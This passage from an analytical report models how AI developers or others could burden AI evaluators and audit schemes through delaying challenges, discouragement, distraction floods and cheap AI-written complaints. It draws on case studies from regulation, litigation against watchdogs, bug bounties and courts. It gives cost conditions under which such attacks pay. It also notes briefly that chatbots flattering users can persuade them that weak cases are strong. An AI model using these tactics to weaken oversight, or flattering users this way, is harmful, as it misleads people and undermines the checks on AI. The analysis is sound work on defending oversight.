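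In that simulation, an extra alert used roughly one inspection, so the attacker needed about as large a budget as the defender. Against the evaluator, with its cost ratio of 20, an attacker would need only a twentieth of the defender's budget. The batches of 30 suggest that an evaluator should avoid responding to each small challenge with a fixed, expensive procedure.

Delay is especially valuable to a company that can keep selling its product in the meantime. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the drug company ViroPharma of using delay to protect its antibiotic Vancocin from cheaper generics. The FTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* lists 46 filings between 2006 and 2012, mostly petitions and comments to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), along with three lawsuits. The FDA had to respond to every petition, and generally did so before or at the same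 time as it approved a generic.

The FTC alleged that the FDA rejected nearly everything ViroPharma asked for, but that the company still delayed generic competition by about 21 months. In July 2010, an FDA employee told a generic manufacturer that its application was ready for approval but that the FDA first had to resolve ViroPharma's petitions. The FDA approved the application in April 2012, on the same day it issued an 85-page response to the petitions. By then, US sales of ViroPharma's drug Vancocin were almost $300 million a year. ViroPharma had once forecast that generic competition would halve revenue within a year, which suggests that a month's delay was eventually worth around $12 million in sales.

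No court decided whether these allegations were true. According to FDAnews' *Shire Division Asks Court to Dismiss FTC Suit over Citizen Petitions*, ViroPharma called the complaint an "exaggerated counting exercise" because the total included parallel filings in two FDA dockets. It also argued that the FTC had not shown the petitions to be baseless. The courts dismissed the case because the FTC could sue there only over a violation under way or about to happen, as the Congressional Research Service's *Will the FTC Need to Rethink its Enforcement Playbook?* (2019) explains. Dechert's *The Third Circuit Clips the Federal Trade Commission’s Wings* (2019), a law firm's note on the appeal, confirms that neither court relied on the substance of the allegations.

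Congress had already tried to reduce the reward for such petitions. Since 2007, the FDA has had to answer them by a deadline, and it may not delay a generic because of a pending petition unless public health requires it. These rules did not cover ViroPharma's first petition, filed in 2006. Despite these rules, the FDA has continued to tell Congress that it is concerned about petitions intended mainly to cause delay. An AI audit scheme that kept its findings in force during a challenge might have similar trouble if its staff were reluctant to act before answering every objection.

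### Discouraging other overseers and hiding what matters

A challenge to one evaluator can also deter evaluators that are never challenged. Suppose a second evaluator expects to make a $15,000 profit from examining the developer's next model. If it thinks there is more than a 37.5% chance of a challenge that costs $40,000 to answer, it would do better to examine another company. The developer then avoids an audit without filing anything against the second evaluator. Buterin's discouragement attacks on blockchains rely on the same effect.

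The challenge can discourage others only if they hear about it, unlike a private threat meant to get a draft softened. That publicity may also draw attention to the finding the developer wants to suppress. This attack is probably most useful to a developer that expects many future audits and cares more about them than about the current one.

An attacker can also use trivial matters to distract overseers from a serious one. Suppose a desk can examine 50 complaints a week and receives exactly 50, one of which is serious. If an attacker adds 150 trivial complaints and the desk chooses which 50 to examine at random, the chance that it examines the serious one that week falls from 100% to 25%. The added complaints would cost $300,000 at the running example's filing fee, so this tactic makes more sense where filing is nearly free. A good system for prioritising complaints would reduce the damage,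 unless the attacker could make its trivial complaints look urgent.

*Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2011) describes a related problem in US regulation. Administrative law doesn't limit the flow of information into an agency, and some rules meant to keep decisions open give participants an incentive to overwhelm the agency with information. Wagner calls the result "information capture", meaning that a party controls or dominates a regulator's decisions through the information it supplies. A response, *Comments on Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2011), agrees that agencies can lose sight of the most important information.

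Information capture can happen without bad faith, because a company that fears leaving out something important has good reason to submit too much. A developer that gives an AI evaluator 10,000 pages of test logs might be hiding a problem or being thorough, and the evaluator has to read the same number of pages either way.

### Keeping an institution weak

An attacker might also want an institution to stay weak for years. *Rational Adversaries and the Maintenance of Fragility* (Hirota, 2025) models when this would be rational. The adversary values the gap between how well others could do by cooperating and how well they actually do, and it receives this payoff once, when it makes cooperation collapse. If the benefits of cooperation are growing, it may prefer to wait, because a later collapse would destroy more.

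In Hirota's model, two people choose whether to cooperate, and each gives some weight to the other's welfare. If the weight is low, neither cooperates, and if it is high, both do. In a range between, each cooperates only if they expect the other to. Cooperation is fragile in this range, so an adversary can end it with few resources. Hirota uses the term "rational stagnation" for when the adversary spends resources to keep the two people in this range.

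At each step, the adversary can cause the collapse now, pay to keep cooperation fragile, or do nothing and perhaps return later. In one of Hirota's examples, keeping cooperation fragile costs 0.1 per period. It saves 0.2 when the adversary eventually causes the collapse, because cooperation would otherwise become harder to break. The adversary is waiting for the benefits of cooperation to rise from a low level to a high one, and it discounts the next period's payoffs by 5%. Paying to maintain fragility is then better than doing nothing if

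0.95 × q × 0.2 > 0.1,

where q is the chance that the benefits rise in the next period. This requires q to be above about 53%. With a chance of one in three, the adversary leaves the system alone until the benefits have risen, and then returns to cause the collapse.

Hirota's theory assumes that the adversary wants others to lose and can influence how fragile their cooperation is. In the example, the adversary also knows how likely the benefits are to grow. Hirota describes this adversary as an analytical ideal type, not a description of any real person or organisation. The paper applies the theory to social media and political trust, not to audits.

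A developer that profits every month from weak oversight has a different motive, because it doesn't need the institution to collapse. Hirota treats such a company as protecting a vested interest. The theory would better fit a hostile state that kept an AI audit scheme fragile while other countries came to depend on it, then discredited it when the damage would be greater. There is no evidence that anyone is doing this.

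### When the attack pays, and how to show it

Let V be the value of everything the attacker gains without a concession, such as delay or a cancelled audit. A filing that the attacker drops before the hearing pays if V is greater than F, the $2,000 filing cost. If the attacker continues to a hearing, the condition is

V + pD > F + c,

where p is the chance of winning, D is the amount at stake and c is the cost of the hearing. In the running example, V would have to exceed $22,000. If a hearing took three months and the finding stayed suspended until then, the attack would pay for any developer that gained more than about $7,300 a month from the suspension.

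This condition doesn't depend on whether the evaluator is willing to settle. Refusing to settle deters attackers who want a settlement, but an attacker who wants delay is deterred only if the challenge no longer causes delay or takes more resources to mount.

To show that a real attack benefited the attacker, a researcher would need to estimate what would have happened without the filings. A longer queue is not enough evidence, since honest complaints might have risen at the same time. The ViroPharma complaint had unusually useful evidence because the FDA employee gave a date when approval was otherwise ready. An AI evaluator's equivalent would be records of when staff would have finished each answer or audit if they had not had to respond to the challenge. The researcher would then have to compare what the developer gained from the delay with what it spent to cause it.

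Motive requires separate evidence. The FTC relied on internal documents and on the timing of filings, including an application that ViroPharma made four days before a competitor expected to start selling its generic. ViroPharma had told its board that its claim in that application was a "long shot". Without such documents, a researcher might check whether a developer held back arguments until an evaluator was about to publish. Hirota warns that an institution's continuing weakness is not evidence that an adversary wants it weak. To show that, one would have to observe the adversary's interventions, estimate how the institution would have developed without them, and find out when and how the adversary benefited.

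Distraction would be easier to test directly. An overseer could add known serious cases to its queue and compare how often reviewers caught them in busy and quiet weeks. Deterrence is harder to measure because an audit that nobody starts leaves little record. A researcher could compare how often evaluators choose to audit developers that have and have not filed challenges. But developers with more safety problems might both attract more audits and file more challenges, which could hide any deterrent effect.

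## Have AI watchdogs been burdened by legal action?

Several groups that monitor technology companies have had to spend heavily to answer legal action from those companies. The main AI case is a set of subpoenas that OpenAI sent to nonprofits in 2025. The social media company X sued two groups that studied its content and advertising, and those suits have produced more evidence about costs and motives. The burden on the groups is clear, but showing that any of these actions was a nuisance attack is much harder. Each company gave another reason for acting, and only one judge is known to have rejected such a reason.

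### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI began as a nonprofit but by 2025 was moving towards a for-profit structure. Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs a competitor, sued to stop the change. In April 2025, OpenAI (2025) responded with counterclaims accusing Musk of a campaign against the company. That August, a judge ruled that Musk had to face these claims, which concerned press statements, social media posts, legal claims and a "sham bid" for OpenAI, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Musk’s lawyers try to stop OpenAI from obtaining bid documents from Meta* (2025).

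OpenAI then looked for evidence that Musk was behind some of its critics. It used subpoenas, legal demands for documents or testimony that a party to a lawsuit can send to people outside the case. Anyone who ignores one risks a penalty for contempt of court. At least seven nonprofits that had criticised OpenAI received subpoenas, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The fullest account, Field's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (The Verge, 2025), names the seven as Encode, the Midas Project, the Future of Life Institute, Ekō, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, the San Francisco Foundation, and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology.

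Some of these groups were tiny. The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies and had helped publish a 50-page report on OpenAI, had one employee, its founder Tyler Johnston. Encode, which had worked on a California AI safety law called SB 53, had three employees. OpenAI sent separate subpoenas to the two organisations, to Johnston, and to Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin. A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's subpoena during dinner.

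Besides asking about its connections with Musk, OpenAI asked the Midas Project to name all its funders and say when and how much each had given. It also asked for every document and message the group had about OpenAI's governance and structure, including communications with journalists and lawmakers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. It asked Encode for all documents about SB 53 or the law's potential effect on OpenAI. It reportedly asked Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology about two other California bills, one of which might have blocked OpenAI's restructuring.

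Only rough figures exist for what this cost the nonprofits. Encode found lawyers who would work for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that the requests would require extensive searches and expensive replies, and that asking a court to cancel them would cost just as much. The Midas Project had brought in less than $75,000 the year before. A full answer costing $40,000, as in the running example, would have used up more than half of that.

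Johnston hired a lawyer, learned that he didn't have to produce everything, and had avoided doing so when Field's article appeared in October 2025. But every insurer he approached for legal cover turned him down, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. Full compliance would also have given OpenAI its former employees' confidential conversations with the Midas Project. People may be less willing to talk to a watchdog that cannot protect its sources.

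### OpenAI's explanation and the courts' response

OpenAI said it was gathering evidence for its defence. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, pointed out that Encode had joined the dispute by filing an amicus brief, a submission from someone outside the case, supporting Musk's position. Kwon called a subpoena about Encode's involvement and funding "a routine step in litigation" (Belanger, 2025, *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*). He said the other nonprofits had also seemed to oppose the restructuring and could in theory have had Musk's backing. He added that delivery by a sheriff was standard procedure, and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53, only commented on how to harmonise it with other standards.

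Ann O'Leary, an attorney for OpenAI, said the company wanted to know who funded these groups and whether their backers held stakes in its competitors. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* quotes her as saying the groups "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" on that question. Secret funding by a competitor would matter both to OpenAI's case and to anyone reading the groups' criticism.

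Some recipients say they had already answered. Ekō had told OpenAI that small online donations supplied more than 70% of its funding and that it had campaigned against Musk. The San Francisco Foundation had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with him. Johnston said that the Midas Project had never taken Musk's money and would have said so if OpenAI had asked. These statements make coordination less likely, but a company in a lawsuit doesn't have to accept its critics' statements without proof.

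The judges in Musk's case were concerned about how much OpenAI was asking for in discovery, the stage when the parties collect evidence. In August 2025, a judge who had let OpenAI investigate Musk's attempts to acquire it said the court was reconsidering, "having seen the scope of the discovery". When Musk's side raised similar objections, OpenAI's lawyers said the relevant requests were targeted and covered "weeks, not years". On August 29, a magistrate judge blocked further discovery for the time being into Musk's $97.4 billion offer for OpenAI and any part Meta had played in it (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*).

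Requests to nonprofits continued after that order, and the Future of Life Institute received a subpoena on October 2. No court appears to have ruled on whether the subpoenas to the nonprofits themselves were proper. OpenAI announced its restructuring later in October, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. In May 2026, a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the claims, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. Because the verdict was about timing, it did not settle whether Musk had backed any of the nonprofits.

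### Were the subpoenas a nuisance attack?

The definition of a nuisance attack fits subpoenas awkwardly, because they don't ask a court to decide who wins. The closest equivalent to winning is finding useful evidence. If each subpoena cost OpenAI $2,000 to prepare and deliver, and proof that Musk was funding its critics would have been worth $10 million to its defence, then sending one was worthwhile at any chance of finding that proof better than 1 in 5,000. On these invented figures, OpenAI could have thought such funding very unlikely and still had a sound reason to send the subpoenas.

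This reasoning applies to the questions about Musk, but not to the request for everything Encode had on SB 53. Calvin asked what OpenAI could gain from learning how Encode had lobbied for the law and whom it had spoken to. OpenAI may have wanted the information for political use, which would be a misuse of the lawsuit but not a nuisance attack, since it would still want the documents. Or it may have wanted to intimidate Encode, as Calvin believes.

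A third possibility is that nobody at OpenAI thought much about the burden on the recipients. Adding another request to a subpoena takes the sender almost no effort, but the recipient has to do the searching, so a company could impose a heavy burden without intending to. In *OpenAI #15*, a commentary very critical of the company, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes that lawyers often escalate unless someone restrains them. He doesn't think this excuses OpenAI, particularly because Kwon defended the requests after they became public.

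The subpoenas also hurt OpenAI, because Calvin's account of them spread widely online. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that the company must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". Musk used the controversy to attack OpenAI in a post that got almost 30 million views. If the aim was intimidation, it backfired with several of the recipients, who criticised the company more loudly afterwards. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation worried that people were now discussing the subpoenas instead of the restructuring.

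### X's lawsuits against its critics

In November 2023, Media Matters for America, a left-leaning nonprofit that monitors the media, reported that X had placed major brands' ads beside pro-Nazi content. Advertisers were leaving the platform, and its owner, Elon Musk, promised a "thermonuclear lawsuit". X then sued Media Matters, accusing it of "knowingly and maliciously" concocting the report, according to The Daily Beast's *Judge Kills Missouri AG’s Elon Musk-Inspired War Against Media Matters*. Four months later, Missouri's attorney general demanded documents from the group as part of a related investigation, which a federal judge then halted.

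A federal judge in Texas allowed X's own suit to proceed in August 2024, according to Robertson's *Judge who owns Tesla stock greenlights X lawsuit against critics*. Media Matters sued X in turn in March 2025, accusing it of "libel tourism", or choosing courts that favour the claimant, according to Michigan Public's *Media Matters sues Elon Musk's X over 'libel tourism' legal assault* (2025).

By then, legal costs had affected the group's work. Media Matters laid off more than a dozen people in May 2024 and, according to Common Dreams, partly blamed the suit. Political Wire's *Top Liberal Group Falls Into Crisis* (2025) quotes a July 2025 New York Times article that put the group's legal fees at about $15 million over 20 months, or $750,000 a month. That figure includes the cost of responding to government investigations, so X's suits account for only part of it.

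The newspaper also reported that Media Matters had tried to settle with Musk, according to an extract in *‘Media Matters’ Barely Hanging on*, a Legal Insurrection blog post hostile to the group. Fox News relayed that the group had reduced its criticism of Musk and of the Federal Trade Commission, which was investigating it. If that is right, X gained something an attacker might want without a settlement or verdict.

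In April 2026, a Texas judge ordered Media Matters to give X lists of its employees and information about its editorial process, according to *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists* (Brewer, 2026). The group laid off more staff in May. *Media Matters' Musk Mayhem* (Darcy, 2026) describes the suit as still under way in June, and there appear to be no later reports of a verdict or settlement.

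X lost a related case accusing advertisers of organising a boycott. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s X Loses Suit Claiming Advertiser Boycott of Platform* (2026) reports that a judge dismissed it in March because X had not shown that an antitrust violation had harmed it. In July, X stopped pursuing its claims against the advertisers' trade group, according to Law360's *X, Ad Group End Fight Over Alleged Ad Boycott Scheme*. Neither event settles whether Media Matters' report was false.

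It is unclear whether the Media Matters suit meets the definition of a nuisance attack. If X had spent $15 million on it and stood to win $100 million, the expected award alone would have justified the suit if X's chance of winning was above 15%. Nobody outside the case can estimate that chance with much confidence. The Texas judge's decision to let the suit proceed is only weak evidence of merit, because at that stage a judge generally asks whether the claims would succeed if the alleged facts were true. As Rosenberg and Shavell warned, a skilled plaintiff can draft a weak complaint that survives this stage.

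The suit also differs from the running example in its costs, because a plaintiff that litigates for years has to pay its own lawyers throughout. If X had spent as much as Media Matters, the cost ratio would have been 1 instead of 20. Media Matters could still have run out of money first, since Musk can afford to spend $750,000 a month for much longer than a nonprofit can. Raising the cost of filing would therefore do little to deter this kind of plaintiff.

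### The one ruling on motive

X also sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which had published research on hate speech on the platform. X accused the group of breaking the platform's terms of service by scraping data (collecting it automatically) for "unsubstantiated and incorrect" reports, according to The Verge's *Elon musk x ccdh lawsuit dismissed*. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024, partly because X had not adequately alleged a loss.

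Breyer also relied on a California law against SLAPPs, or strategic lawsuits against public participation, which are meant more to burden a critic than to win. He wrote that X had sued "in order to punish CCDH for CCDH publications that criticized X Corp.", and perhaps to discourage other critics. The Nightly's *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk’s X against non-profit CCDH thrown out* also quotes him as saying that the tens of millions of dollars X wanted would presumably be enough to "torpedo" a small nonprofit.

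This ruling is the strongest evidence of motive in any of these cases. Fortune (2024) reports that Breyer based it on X's complaint, Musk's tweets and X's other lawsuits, including the one against Media Matters. But Breyer is a trial judge whose ruling X could appeal, and he ruled before any trial at which X's managers might have testified. A plaintiff that wants to punish a critic may also hope to win. With $30 million at stake, a 2% chance of winning would be worth $600,000, which might cover the cost of a case that ends this early. X's failure to show a loss suggests that its chances were lower than that.

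Five months after Breyer cited the Media Matters suit as part of a pattern, the Texas judge allowed that suit to continue. The two decisions are compatible because they concerned different claims, but they show how hard it would be to infer a company's motive from its record in court.

### Why motive is so hard to prove

The dispute over OpenAI's subpoenas is largely about how unusual they were. Suppose 90% of companies trying to intimidate a critic would make requests as broad as OpenAI's, and so would 60% of companies honestly looking for evidence. An observer who first thought the two motives equally likely should put the probability of intimidation at 60%. If only 10% of honest companies would make such broad requests, the probability rises to 90%.

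Nobody has measured these rates, and people who know the field disagree. Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, told NBC News that OpenAI's behaviour was "highly unusual" and "100 percent intended to intimidate". The litigator Ray Seilie pointed out that OpenAI could have made Calvin answer questions under oath for a full day but asked only for documents, which suggested to him that it was sincerely looking for connections with Musk. Mowshowitz accepts that subpoenas are routine but does not think requests this broad are a normal response to an amicus brief.

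A company's behaviour after the first demand may be more informative. A company that only wanted to know about Musk's funding could accept a short sworn statement and withdraw its other requests. It could also offer to pay the recipient's legal fees, which Grimmelmann said OpenAI could have done to show good faith. Paying would remove most of the financial burden without making the documents less useful as evidence, so it should appeal only to a company that wanted the documents. Failing to offer is much weaker evidence, because few companies volunteer to pay a critic's lawyers.

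A plaintiff's response to a settlement offer can also hint at its motive. In Rosenberg and Shavell's model, the plaintiff files in order to settle. Media Matters tried to settle with Musk, but the suit continued, which suggests X wanted something else. It may have sincerely wanted damages or a retraction, or it may have wanted the litigation itself to hurt Media Matters. We can't tell which from the failed talks without knowing the terms each side proposed.

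### Lawsuits against developers

Developers are also sued. OpenAI considers itself the target of a campaign of litigation by Musk, and it defeated his suit in May 2026. The suit wasn't necessarily a nuisance. It survived attempts to end it before trial, and it failed because Musk had brought it too late, which doesn't show that his argument was weak.

Nonprofits could also sue developers. Suppose a group asked a court to stop a company from building more advanced models. The company would have to spend money responding, and might well regard the suit as a nuisance. But the group would value a win enormously, so even a small chance of one could justify the expense of suing. That would make the suit a long shot rather than a nuisance suit, though the group's motives would be no easier to verify than OpenAI's.

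None of these cases involves an AI developer suing an independent evaluator over a safety finding, and no such suit appears to have become public in 2025 or 2026. The nonprofits that OpenAI subpoenaed were mostly advocacy groups, while Media Matters and CCDH studied a social media platform. Evaluators often depend on developers for access to their models, so a developer that disliked a finding could threaten to withdraw access instead of suing.

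## Has cheap AI text overwhelmed the people who review reports and complaints?

Suing a watchdog takes lawyers, so mostly wealthy companies can do it. Filing a report or complaint is much easier, and an AI model can now draft one in minutes for almost nothing. Some of the people who check these submissions are struggling. Google has closed part of a programme for reporting security flaws, the developers of one widely used program say they are close to their limit, and US federal courts receive many more lawsuits from people without lawyers. Most senders seem to want money or redress, so this is flooding rather than a nuisance attack, but it suggests that an attack would cost little.

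### What AI does to the cost ratio

Contrast Security, which sells security software, used AI to look for flaws in a business application with 1.8 million lines of code. The scan took seven hours, cost $315 and returned 3,560 findings. The company estimated that checking them all would cost $128,000 if a security engineer spent 30 minutes on each. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer software curl, quoted this estimate in a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026).

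Each finding therefore cost about 9 cents to produce and $36 to check, a cost ratio of roughly 400. The findings came from a test of a tool, not a flood of reports from outsiders, and the 30-minute checking time is an assumption. But even at three minutes per finding, the ratio would be 40, twice that of the running example.

If AI reduced the developer's filing cost from $2,000 to $100, the cost ratio in the running example would also rise to 400. Filing would then be worthwhile for anyone who valued a dollar of the evaluator's loss at more than a quarter of a cent, instead of five cents. But if $1,000 of the original cost were an official fee, the ratio could not rise above 40, however cheap the writing became.

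A $2,000 filing cost would not deter a developer with $500,000 at stake, so cheaper text hardly affects its decision to file one challenge. It makes more difference to people with less at stake and to anyone who wants to file in bulk. It also weakens two of the evaluator's defences. A one-page denial costing $1,000 was enough to make a $2,000 filing unprofitable, but a $100 filing could still be profitable. An evaluator that receives the same objection ten times can reuse its answer, but AI can word that objection in ten different ways, so someone has to read all ten to find out that they are the same.

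Cheaper work can also turn a nuisance into a long shot worth pursuing for the award. Suppose AI did most of the preparation for the hearing as well, and cut its cost from $30,000 to $8,000. The whole challenge would then cost $8,100, which is less than the expected award of $10,000 for a developer with a 2% chance of winning. The evaluator would have just as much work to do, but the developer would no longer meet the definition of an attacker. Neither would someone who spends 10 cents on a report with a one-in-a-thousand chance of earning a $500 reward.

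### Security reports at Google and curl

A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. Google launched one in 2022 for the open-source software it publishes, such as the programming language Go. On October 1, 2026, it stopped accepting reports of vulnerabilities in the products themselves. Google blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). It promised an update in early 2027.

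Google had tried a milder response first. *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026) says the company warned of a surge in AI-generated reports in March. Some invented an explanation of how an attacker could trigger the flaw. Others identified real coding mistakes that no attacker could reach or that hardly affected security. A real but harmless mistake may well take longer to dismiss than an invented one, because the reviewer has to work out whether it could matter. Google began to demand stronger proof for some reports and stopped paying for certain less important flaws, but seven months later it paused the product reports anyway.

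The curl software is installed on billions of devices. In 2025, a team of seven experienced maintainers, the developers who look after it, checked its security reports. Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, wrote that three or four reports arrived each week. Assessing one could take hours or several days and usually involved several people, and only a small fraction were valid.

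Stenberg tried several ways to keep out reports that nobody had checked before sending, which he described in a talk covered by LWN, a news site for open-source developers. He asked reporters whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked somewhat better, but not well enough. The project ended its bounty in January 2026. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes its explanation that rewards gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

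The worthless reports then largely disappeared, but the workload grew. By April, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. Almost all involved AI. The curl team confirmed 15–16% as vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as before AI-written reports became common, and many of the rest identified ordinary bugs. Better reports take longer to handle because the team has to understand the problem, decide how serious it is, fix it and tell users.

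Stenberg (2026) wrote in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that by October the maintainers were "strained, overloaded and brought to the brink". About ten reports arrived every day during one stretch that month, according to Stenberg's weekly update of October 24, 2026. If each report took eight hours of work in total, the 2025 rate would have needed about 28 hours a week. Ten a day would need 560 hours, twice what seven people can do in a normal working week.

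The curl team considered dismissing all minor vulnerabilities, but it is bound by something like a default rule. Software projects list their vulnerabilities in a public catalogue called CVE, which has an appeals process. Stenberg explained that if curl refused to list a real vulnerability, somebody else would. The team decided instead to handle all but the more serious reports in public from October 26, hoping that others would share the work. This gives criminals slightly longer to exploit the flaws, which puts curl's users at more risk.

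In November, curl received a single automated email from Anthropic that listed 45 claimed vulnerabilities, about three months' worth at the 2025 rate. Stenberg (2026) explains in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the project had asked for the scan. Anthropic's analysis rated 44 of the 45 as low severity and also listed 23 ordinary bugs. A hostile sender could send an equally long email, and the maintainers would have to do a lot of checking to find out that its claims were false.

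Google said in October that most of the automated reports it received were invalid, but by then curl had been receiving mostly good ones for half a year. One likely reason for the difference is that Google still paid for reports and curl did not, so a careless report to curl could not earn anything. But AI models also improved during those months, and the two organisations may have different standards for a valid report. We can't tell from two cases how much of the improvement at curl came from ending the bounty.

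### What is known about AI developers' safety bounties

Other bounty programmes had similar problems in spring 2026. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounties for clients including OpenAI, said that submissions more than quadrupled during three weeks in March, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Most were false alarms or low-quality AI output. The software company Nextcloud paused its bounty in April for the same reason.

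AI developers also pay for reports about the safety of their models, and these programmes are closer to AI oversight than ordinary bug bounties. OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty on March 25 for problems that could cause harm but aren't conventional security flaws. People submit reports through Bugcrowd, and an OpenAI team sorts them. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the company won't pay for a jailbreak, meaning a way around a model's safeguards, if it only produces rude language or information that is easy to find elsewhere.

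There seem to be no public figures on how many reports these safety programmes receive or how many are valid. Bugcrowd's numbers cover all of its clients, so they don't show whether the surge reached OpenAI.

Some safety bounties are less exposed to floods of AI-written reports because they are not open to the public. Anthropic began its programme by invitation only, partly so that it could respond to submissions promptly. In July 2026, OpenAI turned its bounty for biological risks into an ongoing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. A reward that large would attract many speculative entries if anyone could submit one. Both companies also look for "universal" jailbreaks, which must work on a set of questions chosen in advance. A reviewer can test a claimed jailbreak by running it, which should take much less judgement than deciding whether a coding mistake matters.

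### Surges in public services

The 84 surges that Schmitz, Hammond and Chan collected show that the problem extends well beyond software. The researchers looked at 13 areas of government in 12 countries and found cases in 11 of them. They used a language model to suggest 2,288 services that might be affected and then to search the web for evidence about each. One of the researchers checked the results.

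To qualify, a case needed a plausible way for AI to make the service easier to use, evidence that demand had changed, and a public statement attributing the change to AI. The statement could come from the government or a reputable outside source, such as an established news outlet. Fewer than one candidate in twenty qualified. Government officials made the attribution in 58 of the 84 cases, and outside sources alone made it in the other 26.

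Ten of the cases concern regulatory complaints, the category closest to a complaints desk for AI. Nineteen concern courts and other legal services. Cases at some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, rose 55% in 2025, and the courts attributed much of the rise to AI-generated claims.

Submissions grew in length more often than in number. Schmitz and colleagues found greater complexity in 90% of the cases, greater numbers in 60%, and both in half of them. In the German social courts, some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. Limiting the number of filings would not help much with these, since one huge letter can take as long to read as many short ones.

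The researchers say their data cannot show that AI caused the surges. Demand for public services also depends on the economy, policy changes and other factors, and in some of the services it began to rise before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Only 25 cases have figures for volume over time. An official who sees more complaints, some of them obviously written by AI, may blame AI for an increase that had another cause.

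The method also affects which cases were found. The researchers recorded only surges, so they cannot say what share of services had one. Reviewers recognise AI more easily in long written submissions than in short online forms, which may be why text generation accounts for 87% of the cases. Requiring a public attribution probably excludes many real cases and may admit a few false ones. The 84 cases are good evidence that officials in many countries believe this is happening, but not of how common it is.

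So far the damage has been moderate. Schmitz and colleagues found overworked staff and requests for larger budgets, but less strain than some mass campaigns of public comments had caused in the past. The worst cases occurred where the difficulty of applying had previously kept numbers down, and where a successful submission either was valuable to the sender or obliged the agency to do a lot of work. An appeals process for AI audits could easily have both features. Few people now know how to write a credible technical objection to a safety finding, and the process may depend on that to limit appeals more than its designers realise.

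### Lawsuits without lawyers

Court records allow a more careful test. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined about 2.8 million civil cases filed in US federal courts from fiscal year 2008 to 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. People without lawyers brought 11.33% of the cases filed before ChatGPT's release and 16.94% of those filed after it. By the last quarter of the period, their share was 22.3%.

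Self-represented plaintiffs filed 6,423 cases in an average quarter after the release, compared with 4,152 before. Total cases rose by only 2.9%, because plaintiffs with lawyers filed slightly fewer. The share of self-represented plaintiffs had been almost flat for years, then began to rise by about three percentage points a year. This pattern remained after Cohen-Sasson adjusted for the court district, the type of case and the pandemic. It fits the gradual spread of AI, but it would also fit any other cause that grew steadily after 2022.

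To look for AI more directly, Cohen-Sasson analysed the text of 12,842 complaints from two categories of case where the increase was especially large. The test flagged a complaint as AI-written if it scored highly on a combination of similar sentence lengths, words that AI models favour and a varied vocabulary. Some people write like this without AI, so Cohen-Sasson subtracted the share of complaints from before ChatGPT that also scored highly. That left 13.9% of the newer complaints written without a court's standard form, or 9.8% when standard-form complaints were included.

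If AI wrote 9.8% of all self-represented complaints, that would be about 630 in an average quarter. The increase was 2,271, so AI-written complaints could account for only about 28% of it, even if none of them would have been filed without AI. AI's true share of the increase could be larger, because the test misses complaints that people wrote themselves after asking a chatbot for advice.

The flagged complaints looked more professional than the others but did worse in court. The comparison covers only freely written complaints filed after ChatGPT's release.

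| | Flagged as AI-written | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Typical number of legal citations per 1,000 words | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Filed by someone new to the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Dismissed | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Won by the plaintiff, if a court gave judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The difference in wins means little, because only 47 flagged cases had a clear judgment and plaintiffs won about three of them. The difference in dismissals is more reliable, but it may partly reflect timing. The outcome figures cover only cases that have ended, and flagged complaints are newer on average because they became more common over time. A new case can have ended only if it ended quickly, and dismissals tend to come early, so they would be over-represented among the newest completed cases. The gap may shrink as more cases finish.

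Cohen-Sasson suggests several reasons why polished complaints might fail. AI is good at supplying citations, but judges look for specific facts that make a claim plausible. Easier drafting may also lead people to file weaker cases that they would once have abandoned. And chatbots tend to agree with their users, which could persuade someone that a weak case is strong. A plaintiff misled in this way would be bringing Rasmusen's "empty-head, pure-heart" suit.

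These lawsuits also show that a modest fee does not deter everyone. Courts waive the filing fee for people who cannot afford it, and the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. If those rates applied to the average quarter, about three-quarters of the additional cases came from people without a waiver, who apparently thought their case was worth the fee.

Nearly half of the flagged cases ended before the defendant had to answer, so judges and court staff did much of the work. An AI evaluator in the running example would lack that protection, because nobody else would read the developer's challenge first.

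### Would anyone recognise an attack?

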